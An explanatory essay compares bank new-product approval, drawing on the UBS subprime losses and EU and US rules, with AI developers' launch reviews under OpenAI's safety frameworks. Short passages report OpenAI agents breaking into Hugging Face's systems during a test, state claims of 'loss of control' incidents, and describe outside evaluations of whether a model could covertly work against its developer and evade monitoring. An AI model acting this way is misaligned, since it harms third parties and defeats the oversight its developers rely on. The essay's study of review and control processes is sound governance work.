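# New-product approval in banks and launch sign-off at AI developers

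## What new-product approval and launch review are

New-product approval is the formal review that a bank carries out before it sells or trades a product that is new to the bank or significantly changed. Staff from risk, legal, compliance, finance and operations examine the proposal, and a committee decides whether the product may go ahead and on what terms. Launch review is the equivalent at a company that develops AI models. Before a model or feature reaches users, staff test its capabilities and safeguards and give the results to someone with the authority to release it. Banks' reviews are subject to detailed rules, which regulators tightened after heavy losses on complex products. AI developers mostly wrote their own procedures, and did so within the last few years.

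### One product at a bank

Suppose a bank's trading desk wants to sell private savers a five-year note that pays 6% a year. At the end, savers get their money back unless a share index has fallen by more than 40%, in which case they lose the same percentage as the index. The desk hopes to sell €200 million of the note in the first year.

The head of the desk acts as sponsor, the person in the business who proposes the product and is accountable for it. O'Reilly's *New Product Proposals*, a practitioner's chapter in a handbook for the finance staff who check trading results, describes a financial test that a proposal must pass before the control staff hear of it. The business forecasts profit, balance sheet and capital use, commonly year by year over three to five years, because banks have little spare staff or capital and do not want to use it on products that will not make money. This order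 makes sense, but it means that by the time the risk function (the staff who assess risk independently of those who build and sell the product) opens the file, the business already has an estimate of the profit it would lose if the product were refused.

Due diligence comes next. Risk staff ask how the bank will hedge a five-year promise, and what it loses if the index drops 20% in a week. Lawyers read the contract. Compliance staff ask who may buy the note and whether a saver would understand where the 6% comes from. Finance has to value the note every evening, although no market quotes a price for it. Operations staff ask whether the bank's systems can book the note or whether somebody will have to keep it on a spreadsheet, because a position outside the main systems can easily drop out of the risk reports.

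The committee meets with the business and the control functions present and, in this case, approves the note with conditions. The desk may sell no more than €50 million until finance has tested its valuation method, and it may not sell to clients who have never held shares. They will all review the note again after six months. This is a conditional approval, meaning permission to launch on stated conditions, some of which the desk must meet before the first sale and others by a set date afterwards.

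The committee follows a procedure set in advance. *New products and significant changes*, a guidance page from the National Bank of Belgium (NBB), says a bank should have a well-documented policy, approved by its governing body, that covers new markets, products and services, significant changes to existing ones, and exceptional transactions.

### One model at an AI developer

The best-documented comparable sequence for a model release is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's written procedure for models that might enable severe harm. It covers models' ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, and speed up AI research. For each ability, OpenAI has set two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate a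 whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems with no human involved.

The release starts with automated capability tests, for which staff have set score thresholds in advance. They run the model at its strongest settings and use a version that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker will look for a way around refusals. If staff need more evidence after seeing the results, they can add slower work such as expert red-teaming (specialists attacking the system to find its weaknesses), laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to bring out a model's abilities. Risk staff at a bank have a similar worry about their valuation models, but they can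 at least state the most the bank could owe on the note.

These tests can change which safeguards a developer thinks a model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that further evaluations had added to an earlier suspicion about its model Astra. The company now believed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

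Staff then test the safeguards and write a report that lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, matches each with a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguard works and estimates the remaining risk. Red-teamers can test the model's refusals by measuring how much effort it takes to break them, and test monitoring by simulating misuse and checking how much of it the monitors catch.

The results of both sets of tests go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a different form of release. OpenAI wants these requests to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety and Security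 Committee, the committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board that oversees safety decisions, can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

At launch, the AI developer publishes a system card, its report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI has committed to disclosing the scope of testing and its reasons for releasing a major model, though it may redact or summarise this information. Banks have no real equivalent. A client who buys the note gets documents about it, but the approval file stays inside the bank, where supervisors can ask to see it.

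Two later documents add to the sequence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, includes a written justification for accepting the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. To explain who decides, the company refers readers to the older procedure, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach when it published the new framework on 28 May. By August it was preparing another version of the older procedure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review when a model moves from research in sealed-off environments to use by employees, and another when it moves from there to the public.

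The review happens this early because a model can do damage before launch. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A note that a bank has not yet sold cannot cause that kind of harm, so the bank can reasonably put its main approval check just before the first sale.

Other developers follow broadly the same order. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists shared elements that include evaluations at set times (before deployment, during training and after deployment), conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight. METR adds that each policy still takes its own approach to the risk.

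### The three lines

Banks divide the work behind an approval into "three lines". The first line is the business desk, which designs the note, sells it and owns the risk. The second is risk and compliance staff, who measure the risk, set limits and check the desk's work against the rules. The third is internal audit, which later checks whether the first two lines did what they were supposed to do, for instance whether the €50 million cap in the illustration was entered in the trading system. The European Banking Authority, which writes guidelines for banks across the EU, covers risk management, compliance and internal audit separately in its *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025).

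The risk function must be independent of the desk because the desk can collect bonuses years before a product loses money. Suppose the desk earns 2% on each note when it sells it. On €200 million of notes, that comes to €4 million in the first year, and bonuses follow in the same year. Any loss may arrive in year five, when the head of the desk may be working somewhere else. If the reviewer's pay also came out of the desk's profits, the reviewer would have the same reason to focus on the first year and ignore the fifth. Even honest people can misjudge the risk, because those who have spent eight months on a product tend to believe its hedge will work.

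So independence depends on fairly ordinary arrangements: a reporting line to the chief risk officer instead of the head of trading, pay that does not rise with sales, and some protection against dismissal. EU law, for example, bars a bank from removing its head of risk without prior approval from the supervisory side of its board.

Independence also has a drawback, because independent reviewers know less about the product. The desk built the valuation model, and the risk staff may have had it for two weeks. If they adopt the desk's numbers without checking them, their independence is only formal. The problem is worse for AI developers, because the people best able to get a new model to show a dangerous ability are often those who trained it.

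The lines are harder to identify at an AI developer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does much of what a bank's risk function does at approval, but the leadership that decides on the launch also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the group as a cross-functional group of company leaders, while the accompanying summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes its members as "internal safety leaders". A group that included heads of product would resemble the bank model less than one made up of safety staff.

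It is disputed whether the group still has its permanent staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). As for the third line, the audits described in OpenAI's two frameworks concern security controls. Neither framework gives auditors the job of checking afterwards whether a launch decision followed the procedure.

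### Veto, joint approval and escalation right

A reviewer can be entirely independent and still have no power over the launch. That depends on the decision rights.

A veto is a power to stop a launch, and the business side cannot override it. If the chief risk officer refuses the note, the desk can redesign it or drop it, but nobody responsible for sales can launch it anyway. A chief executive is responsible for revenue as well as risk, and so counts as part of the business side. If the chief executive can overrule the refusal, the chief risk officer has strong influence but not a veto.

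Joint approval means that a launch needs the consent of both the business side and the risk function. A new note, for example, cannot go on sale until both the head of trading and the chief risk officer have signed. If the risk function refuses, the result is the same as with a veto. The two differ when the risk function has not yet answered. If it has only a veto, the launch goes ahead on the planned date, whereas under joint approval the launch waits and the desk has to ask for a decision.

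An escalation right is a right to take an objection to a higher level, which then decides. A compliance officer who loses the argument over selling the note to private savers can take the matter to the board's risk committee, but doing so does not in itself stop the launch. How useful the right is depends on who sits on that committee and whether the launch waits for its decision. If sales begin on Monday and the committee meets the following week, clients will already own the product when the committee hears her objection.

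Firms can combine these rights, and the combination may be weaker than its parts. If two signatures are required but the chief executive settles any deadlock, each signatory can only escalate a dispute, and the chief executive decides it. A right to recommend is weaker still, because the person who receives the recommendation can decide otherwise. Formally, OpenAI's advisory group has only this right.

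### Where the two industries differ

The first difference is who bears the loss when the review gets it wrong. A bank that hedges the note badly loses its own capital, and the clients who bought the note lose savings if the index collapses. Bank failures also hurt people who never dealt with the bank, as the 2008 crisis showed, but much of the risk is still priced inside the firm. Because the sponsor's forecast includes capital use, the chief risk officer can argue with the desk in the financial terms it already uses.

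A model's harms can fall almost entirely on outsiders. OpenAI's governance framework counts among systemic risks a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The older framework sets a far higher bar for "severe harm": thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In either case, most victims would be neither customers nor shareholders, and revenue forecasts don't account for harm to them. Courts may later make the developer pay. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the executive deciding on a release has to weigh a known launch date against a liability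 that nobody can yet estimate.

The two industries also differ in how fully a firm can withdraw a product. When people use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict it or switch it off the same day. Once the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and run it, and the developer can't restrict or switch off those copies. For this reason, OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can bring an existing model back into review, and its testers should then also try training the model further, as an attacker could. A bank's note falls between these two cases. The bank can stop selling it at any time, but it still owes what it promised on every note already sold, and it would have to buy those notes back to end the contracts early.

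Switching off a hosted model also has limits, because the developer must first notice the misuse and cannot recover a weapon recipe that a user has already copied. OpenAI chooses which abilities to track partly by whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Withdrawing a model is therefore less useful than it appears against the risks that OpenAI's launch review is meant to catch.

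Finally, supervisors oversee banks continuously and do not wait for a product to fail before looking at how the bank approved it. Under guidance reproduced by Better Regulation, a service for regulatory texts, supervisors should assess whether a bank has a documented approval policy and whether its risk and compliance functions are appropriately involved in approving new products. Because the guidance applies to many banks, a chief risk officer who refuses a product has some assurance that competitors face similar questions.

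AI developers have much less of that assurance. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. It pointed to its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI was arguing for shared standards that would also bind its rivals, so it had an interest in stressing this disadvantage, but anyone inside a lab who wants to delay a launch does face the problem it describes.

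Outside scrutiny of AI developers has begun to grow. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access" to models, training data and staff. They will study, among other things, whether a model could covertly work against its developer and whether the company's monitoring would detect it. ITPro's article describes assessments and published reports but doesn't mention any power for the evaluators to delay a release.

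## How losses on complex products changed bank approval

UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, mostly on securities tied to American home loans. Most of its competitors lost far less. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised UBS, investigated and published a summary of its findings, *Subprime Crisis* (2008). Among other things, the Commission examined which approval procedure UBS had used for these securities, and when in each deal.

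### What UBS was holding

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. Banks bought thousands of them, pooled them and sold bonds that paid out of the borrowers' monthly instalments. They then put many of these bonds into a second pool and sold claims on it in slices that take losses in a fixed order. This security is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and its "super senior" slice takes losses last.

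Suppose, using invented numbers, that a CDO holds $1 billion of mortgage bonds. Investors in the lower slices have put in $400 million and take the first losses. The super senior slice is the other $600 million, and its holder loses nothing until the pool has lost 40% of its value.

That is a wide margin as long as borrowers default for unrelated reasons, but when house prices fall across a whole country, many default together. The CDO desk at UBS added to the danger by concentrating on "mezzanine" CDOs. CFO magazine reported that these earned higher fees but fell further in value when markets seized up. The bonds in a mezzanine CDO are themselves middle slices of mortgage pools, so a moderate rise in defaults can wipe out a large share of them at once. Rating agencies gave super senior slices their top grade, AAA. The Commission objected that this AAA did not mean the same as the AAA on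 a government bond, because the slices underneath can erode suddenly in a falling market.

Investors thought the super senior slice was almost riskless, so it paid very little interest. Few outsiders wanted it, and the desk kept it. Just before the crisis, UBS held about $50 billion of super senior slices, and it lost about $21.7 billion on them, more than on any other single position. Unsold slices made up only part of this holding. UBS had also bought $20.8 billion of them from other firms, according to its April 2008 report to shareholders, which Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

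Almost all the rest of the write-downs, about $21.1 billion, came from two other parts of the bank. One was the desk that looked after the group's spare cash, which had put around $30 billion into bonds backed by mortgages, car loans, credit card debt and similar debt. The other was Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house fund business UBS had set up so that wealthy clients could invest alongside the bank.

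### Why the position looked safe

The desk treated the super senior slices as a carry trade, in which a trader borrows at a low rate, buys something that pays slightly more, and keeps the difference. UBS had a very good credit rating and could borrow cheaply. Until the summer of 2007 it passed that money on to all its business lines on the same terms, however they used it. The difference between the two rates was tiny, so the trade was only worth doing in very large amounts and was designed that way from the start.

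The desk also bought some protection against losses. For the largest group of super senior slices, it typically covered only 2% to 4% of the position. According to the passages that Salmon quotes, UBS based that level on a statistical analysis of past price movements, and the desk then considered the position fully hedged. For example, if a desk held $1 billion of super senior securities with protection on the first 3%, and the securities lost 30% of their value, the protection would pay $30 million and the bank would bear the other $270 million. By the end of 2007, trades of this type had produced about 63% of the super senior losses.

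Insuring the whole position would have cost more, and according to CFO, UBS tended to choose the cheaper hedges. Full insurance also had a weakness, because UBS bought it from specialist bond insurers that became less able to pay when CDOs lost value. The bank had not taken that link into account.

Positions that the desk counted as hedged largely vanished from the figures that senior managers received, and managers had no concise overview of the total. The Commission wrote that the positions "disappeared from the radar screen". UBS reported its mortgage exposure net of hedges, so a slice with 3% protection could show up as no exposure. Its main measure of market risk was value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. Super senior slices barely changed this estimate. Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* noted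 that UBS had based its estimates on five years of mostly favourable markets. The bank's stress tests had the same weakness.

### How the deals got through approval

UBS had two procedures that could have applied. A New Business Initiative, its form of new-product approval, was a review of a whole line of business before it started. The procedure for a "Transaction Requiring Prior Approval" covered one deal at a time.

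The CDO deals went through the second route. Staff approved each securitisation separately and relatively late in the deal. They handled the 2–4% hedging trades the same way, although the Commission thought their volume called for a New Business Initiative. UBS was preparing one in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed.

UBS made things worse by starting approval of a hedging trade only after it had bought or kept the super senior slice that the trade was supposed to protect. Refusing the trade at that point would have left the bank holding the slice without a hedge. The Commission suggested that this may have turned approval of the slices themselves into a "fait accompli".

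Control staff at UBS reviewed and signed deal after deal, and the bank did not approve the products for one use and then quietly put them to another. But the staff never put the strategy as a whole through a new-business approval, which would have required someone to ask how much of it UBS was willing to own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer receives a $500 million deal with a top rating and a hedge that the desk calls complete. The reviewer has little reason to refuse it. The same is true of the hundredth such deal, but approving that one brings the bank's total holding to $50 billion.

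The desk's business had also changed. A desk that packages mortgages and sells every slice earns a fee and carries the risk for weeks or months. If it keeps the biggest slice of each deal, it becomes a long-term investor in American housing. Today a bank would have to consider whether that change was significant enough to need a fresh review.

In its many reviews of UBS's investment bank, internal audit never warned about subprime securities, but it repeatedly warned about how the investment bank handled both approval procedures. That detail calls for some caution because the Commission relied partly on the bank's own report, which internal audit helped produce. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* records that the report came from UBS's general counsel and internal audit, with help from outside lawyers and PricewaterhouseCoopers. The accountants KPMG also read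 it, but only to confirm that the shareholder version was a reasonable summary of the longer one. However, the Commission also made its own inquiries and interviewed the people responsible, and it confirmed the bank's account in all relevant aspects.

Dillon Read Capital Management was a different sort of failure. It was clearly a new business, with its own staff and clients and the backing of the group's top executives, and a full review was the obvious course. UBS instead launched it in a hurry in June 2006, after what the bank's own report later called a "(limited) prior assessment". The report also mentioned concerns about the lack of a comprehensive business plan. UBS closed the unit in May 2007, and its strategies accounted for about 22% of the group's write-downs.

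The staff who managed UBS's spare cash, and the control staff who checked them, assumed that they could sell the bonds within a month at an acceptable price. When they could not, UBS wrote down almost $2 billion on its liquidity reserve. This failure had little to do with product approval.

### Whether a full review would have helped

The Commission thought that a timely New Business Initiative "may have led to the introduction of a nominal ceiling" on the trades, and that the ceiling may then have limited the exposure. A nominal ceiling is a cap on the face value of what the bank holds, before any allowance for hedges or ratings. The €50 million cap on the illustrative note in the previous section is an example.

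Unlike most other controls, a ceiling works even if everybody has misjudged the risk. A reviewer in 2006 who believed in the AAA rating could still have asked why UBS needed more than, say, $10 billion of the same thing. The Commission observed that a limit on face value would have offset the weakness in the bank's risk measures, and that most business lines had no such limit.

The review probably would not have gone much further than that. Its members would have worked from the same ratings, value-at-risk figures and stress tests as everybody else. The traders, the staff who valued the positions and the staff who controlled them all underestimated the risk, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone in risk control had recognised the danger and looked away. Giving those people a veto would have changed nothing, since they saw no reason to use it. UBS's senior management did reject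 proposals that looked risky at the time, repeatedly turning down the investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and for particular loans to heavily indebted companies.

The CDO and mortgage desks wanted to grow, and in 2007 they were asking for higher limits. Fixed-income managers wrote in a paper at the end of May that they expected considerable further growth in securitisation. A ceiling would have come under pressure as soon as it was set. In March 2007 a senior risk committee considered a proposal for hard limits on the balance sheet and rejected it for the time being.

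Still, the bank had information that a broader review might have picked up. Its research analysts were publishing gloomy work on subprime lending, including an investor presentation titled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so their work would not have settled the question either. In its analysis of the losses at Dillon Read, internal audit had told the senior risk committee that a AAA slice of a CDO could deteriorate quickly. The committee asked for an in-depth study of whether the investment bank faced similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

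According to Lanka Business Online, UBS also acknowledged in the shareholder report that its market risk controllers had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk while the holdings were growing. The Commission linked this kind of reluctance to daily pressure from traders for quick, favourable decisions.

It is therefore impossible to know how much of the $21.7 billion a proper review would have saved. The Commission refused to blame the write-downs on obvious errors in the control processes. It described a chain of strategic decisions, weak follow-up and too little scepticism, and UBS did not try to weigh the causes against one another. The approval failure is best seen as a missed chance to cap the position. It was probably the bank's easiest chance, because a cap agreed before the desk began buying would not have required anyone to sell.

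### From the losses to the rules

Other banks had done similar things. In the autumn of 2007 supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States reviewed eleven of the largest banking and securities firms. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) attributes most of the losses up to the end of 2007 to concentrated exposure to subprime securities. Some firms had made a strategic decision to keep super senior slices in amounts that "far exceeded the firms' understanding of the risks".

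In his covering letter to the Financial Stability Forum, an international body of financial authorities, the chairman said the supervisors planned to seek higher capital charges for some securitised assets and better liquidity management. National supervisors would also review their guidance on risk management and valuation, and strengthen it where appropriate. The letter did not specifically mention product approval, which could at most be covered by that review.

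The banking industry was more direct on this point in its own recommendations, also from 2008. It recommended that the risk organisation explicitly approve new products that carry risk, and that key products need joint approval. Kirkpatrick (2009) concluded in *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis*, a study for the OECD, that the crisis was to an important extent a failure of corporate governance, including risk management systems and executive pay. He also found some accounting standards and regulatory requirements insufficient.

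In the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA) covers the approval process in its guidelines on internal governance. It issued the first set in 2011, replaced it in 2017 and again in 2021, and consulted on a further revision in 2025. Under the guidelines, every bank should have the documented approval policy described in the previous section.

Under the 2017 and 2021 guidelines, risk and compliance staff should be involved in approving new products and significant changes. They should assess the risks fully and objectively under a variety of scenarios and say whether the bank can manage those risks. The risk function should also keep an overview of how products spread across business lines and have the power to require a change to an existing product to go through the full approval procedure.

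That last power fits the UBS case closely. Under such a rule, a risk officer who noticed that the desk had done its fortieth hedging trade of the same type could have demanded a review of the whole business instead of treating each trade as a single deal. The overview matters as much as the power, because without it she might not have noticed the pattern. The UBS reports that might have given her that overview showed positions net of their hedges.

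The guidelines give the risk function less power over the decision than the industry's 2008 recommendations did. A risk function that is "involved in approving" a product can still be overruled, whereas one whose explicit approval is required can block it. The section on who can block a launch covers what this means for a chief risk officer who objects.

The legal force of these texts varies, and the line between binding rules and guidance does not run where a reader might expect:

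| Text | What it requires | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Industry recommendations, 2008 | Explicit approval by the risk organisation; joint approval of key products | Voluntary |
| EBA guidelines, 2011, 2017 and 2021 | A documented approval policy, with risk and compliance staff involved | Guidance that banks and supervisors must make every effort to follow |
| EU banking law | An independent risk function with access to the board | Binding |
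| EU investment services law, since 2018 | An approval process for each financial instrument before a firm markets it to clients | Binding |

National supervisors must either follow EBA guidelines or tell the EBA why they don't intend to. A supervisor that adopts the guidelines uses them to judge the banks it oversees, so it is likely to challenge a bank that ignores them, even though ignoring them does not break a statute.

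The strictest duty, in the last row of the table, protects clients. A bank that designs a savings note must approve it and define its target market (the clients it is meant for) before selling it. The duty does little about a security that the bank makes and keeps, because no client is buying it. UBS's largest single loss came from that kind of holding. For a bank's own positions, the detailed approval steps are still guidance, and the law requires only that the bank manage risk properly.

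A supervisor can act on a general duty alone, at least after the fact. In 2008 the Swiss Commission concluded that UBS had not correctly assessed or adequately limited the risks of its super senior slices and similar holdings. It called this "a grave omission" and a violation of the requirement of proper business conduct under Swiss banking law. The Commission considered UBS's rejection of limits on its balance sheet a legitimate business judgement, and it took no action against any individual. It also said that the large severance payments to some of those who had left "appear irritating".

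### Whether the tighter process reduced losses

In September 2008 the Commission found UBS's proposed remedies appropriate, but said that they would take time to put into practice and that nobody could yet reliably assess their effect.

The supervisors' review of eleven firms comes closer to a test because it compared banks that lost heavily with banks that did not. The better performers shared information about risk across the whole firm, and their senior managers took a critical approach to valuing complex securities both before and during the crisis. These firms also controlled their balance sheets more tightly. The covering letter credits these everyday management practices, but not approval committees.

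Even for those practices the evidence is limited. The supervisors relied mainly on detailed discussions with the firms. When they made their judgements, they already knew which firms had lost money, and they finished before the turmoil had ended. They wrote only that certain practices "may be associated with" good or bad results. A bank that came through 2007 well could have had better controls or could have been slower to get into subprime securities.

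It is even harder to separate the effect of approval from the effects of other changes made at the time. Around the middle of 2007, UBS introduced hard limits on its balance sheet and began charging its desks more realistic rates for funding. Supervisors were also pressing for higher capital charges on some securitised assets. Each of these changes would make a $50 billion carry trade less attractive, whether or not a committee had reviewed it. If a bank's losses on complex products then fell, the approval process would be only one possible reason.

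A convincing test would need something like a group of banks that tightened approval at different times, with data on their new-product losses before and after the change. It would also need to count the cost of good products that a stricter committee refused or delayed, which loss figures leave out. Approval files would help, but banks keep them internal. The case for the tighter process therefore depends on reconstructions like the Commission's, in which a ceiling "may" have limited the damage.

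## Deciding which launches need a full review

Somebody first has to decide whether a launch needs a review. UBS got this decision wrong when its staff approved the mortgage business one deal at a time. A committee can't use its powers on a change it never sees because the desk filed it as routine.

The EBA's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) lists what a bank should examine before it launches a new product or makes a significant change, including compliance with the rules, accounting, pricing models, the effect on risk and capital, and whether the bank has enough staff and the right tools. Compliance staff should give a documented opinion beforehand. The decision should name the people responsible, and the bank should not start until it has the resources to understand and manage the risks. If a change counts as neither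 new nor significant, the desk can skip most of these steps.

### What banks count as new

Instead of defining a new product itself, the EBA expects each bank to define "new product/market/business" and "significant changes" in its approval policy, and to list the internal functions that take part in the decision. The board approves the policy, so it formally decides what counts as new. The NBB refers Belgian banks to the same paragraphs and adds no definition of its own.

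The EBA indicates that a bank's new-product approval policy should cover products, markets, material changes to related processes, such as a new arrangement with an outside supplier, and changes to IT systems. It may also cover mergers, new subsidiaries and changes to the bank's own risk procedures. A bank that hands the daily valuation of an existing savings note to an outside firm may have made a change that its policy covers, even though its clients still hold the same note.

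It makes sense to let each bank define what counts as a new product, because a first interest-rate swap is new to a small savings bank, while a large dealer trades swaps all day. A single definition would be too strict for the dealer or too loose for the savings bank. However, a bank that wants fewer reviews can write a narrow definition. A supervisor can read the definition and object to it, but checking the hundreds of changes that staff have sorted under it is much harder.

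The latest revision barely changes this part of the guidelines. The EBA has published the final version, and the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026) notes that it will apply two months after publication in all EU languages. The firm's list of main changes covers managers' duties, branches of non-EU banks, conflicts of interest and diversity, but not new-product approval. In the 2025 draft, the visible edit to the section on new products replaced "outsourcing" with "third party".

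The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017) defines the three categories in its title. New products include those that a bank offers for the first time and those that it brings back after a substantial period. Counting returning products as new makes sense, since the staff who understood them may have left. Modified products differ substantially from existing ones in "nature, terms, purpose, scale, or use", in a way that alters their underlying risk. Expanded products go beyond the bank's current customers, markets, venues or delivery channels.

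If the bank changes the illustrative five-year note from the first section so that savers start to lose money when the index has fallen by 25% instead of 40%, it has modified the note. If it has sold the note only to companies and now offers the identical contract to private savers, it has expanded the product. A reviewer who compares only the contracts would find no change in the second case, even though the new buyers may understand the note far less well.

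The definition of a modified product has widened. OCC (2004), which the 2017 text replaced, described modifications as changes in a product's terms or nature that significantly alter its risk, such as a significant change in underwriting standards. The 2017 definition adds changes in purpose, scale and use. This would have mattered in a case like UBS's, where the purpose and scale of the super senior slices changed but their terms stayed the same.

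"Substantially" is still a matter of judgement, so the OCC also relies on management telling others about the change. Management should inform the board of all material new activities. It should also discuss its plans with the bank's OCC examiners before developing them, particularly if they depart substantially from the existing business plan. The EBA's section on new products has no such step. However, the EBA's guidelines let independent risk staff demand a full review, whereas the OCC only asks management to consult them.

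### What brings a model back into review

An AI model changes more often than a savings note, and in more ways. The developer can train it further, connect it to new tools, let it work unattended for longer, offer it through a partner or in another country, or give its own staff access.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers models that meet the definitions in Californian and EU law, which depend on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. OpenAI notes that its older Preparedness Framework does not depend on these compute thresholds. Such thresholds are useful because product staff cannot easily argue that a model is exempt. But compute is a rough guide to danger, because a model below the threshold may do more harm with good tools than a larger one without them.

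Each covered model goes through automated evaluations before deployment, and what happens next depends on what has changed. The table compares OpenAI's framework with the closest OCC categories for banks, though the matches are approximate.

| Change | Closest category for a US bank | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | New product | Automated evaluations before deployment |
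| Further training of a released model | Modified (nature) | Reassessment if capabilities change materially; a lighter evaluation is possible |
| New tools or integrations | Modified (use) | Reassessment if they materially increase risk |
| Longer unattended work | Modified (scale or use) | No trigger of its own |
| New partner or country | Expanded | No trigger of its own |
| Use by the developer's staff only | Change to an internal process | Covers some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |

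OpenAI has committed to reassess a model subject to the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risk has been "materially undermined". Reassessment means carrying out a new risk assessment and updating the model's safety report as appropriate. A change to the model can provide such grounds, but so can a serious incident, even if nobody has altered the model.

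New tools deserve particular attention because they can move a model across a danger threshold without further training. OpenAI defines its highest tier for cyberattacks partly by what a "tool-augmented model" can do. A model can also reach the highest biological tier if someone connects it to equipment that lets it produce a dangerous agent from start to finish without human help. A review of the model on its own would miss both. OpenAI also warns that better scaffolding, the software that people build around a model, can make it less certain what the model can do, and outsiders can improve that software after launch without asking OpenAI.

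Longer unattended work is harder to use as a trigger. The tiers for loss of control describe a model that can run on its own for extended periods, but OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they cover risks related to AI improving itself. A product manager who extends an agent's working time from one hour to ten therefore has no fixed number to check against. To trigger a review, the change would need to alter the model's capabilities or its use "materially", and somebody has to judge whether it does.

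Launches in a new country or through a new partner fit least well into OpenAI's framework. It has no separate category for them, although a partner's product could count as a use that materially increases risk. For a bank, new customers and new channels are enough to start a review. A new country or partner can weaken safeguards, because the people who watch for misuse may not read the local language and a partner may apply weaker filters than the developer does. A trigger that depends mainly on capability is likely to miss these changes. One argument for leaving out a separate category is that a model can design the same attack code for a user in any country.

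The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but only in some cases to internal use, where a model might get around oversight. In November, OpenAI described a separate review that goes further, for when a model moves from sealed-off research to use by employees. Other developers write their own policies, so a change that reopens the review at one company may not do so at another.

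### The lighter evaluations

OpenAI "may from time to time" run evaluations lighter than a full assessment to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or its report needs an update. It may do this when, for example, it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk may have changed materially.

A test that takes little effort is useful here because staff can repeat it often, and a company that ships updates every few weeks could hardly run a full assessment for each. But OpenAI has not promised to run it. The second occasion for running it is also slightly circular, because the company must have a reason to suspect a change before it runs the test that would reveal one. The test would be most valuable for an update that everybody believes is harmless, so a better rule would be to run it on every update.

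OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not changed materially since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. The exemption for an upcoming release saves work on a report that will soon be out of date. However, if the new model is delayed by three months, the old report stays in force longer than expected, and the framework does not cover that case.

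### Three small changes in one update

Whoever sorts the changes also has to decide whether to judge them one by one. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has fully reviewed a model and found that it completes a certain cyberattack 6% of the time. The attack has eight steps, and the model has a 70% chance of getting each step right and time for one attempt. Under the developer's rule, a change needs a full review if it raises the success rate to 25% or more.

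The next update contains three changes. Further training raises the success rate per step to 75%. A new tool handles two of the steps, leaving six. A longer time limit gives the model a second attempt, assumed for simplicity to be independent of the first.

| Version | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.70⁸ | 6% |
| Further training only | 0.75⁸ | 10% |
| New tool only | 0.70⁶ | 12% |
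| Second attempt only | 1 − (1 − 0.70⁸)² | 11% |
| All three | 1 − (1 − 0.75⁶)² | 32% |

If staff score the three changes separately, none comes near the 25% limit, and the update goes out without a full review. Adding up the separate scores gives the same result, because the changes add about 4, 6 and 5 percentage points on their own, which would raise the success rate from 6% to only 21%. Together, the changes raise it to 32%, so the update needs a full review. They multiply one another's effect because the better-trained model has fewer steps to get right and two chances to do it. Staff would therefore have to test the updated model in the form users will get.

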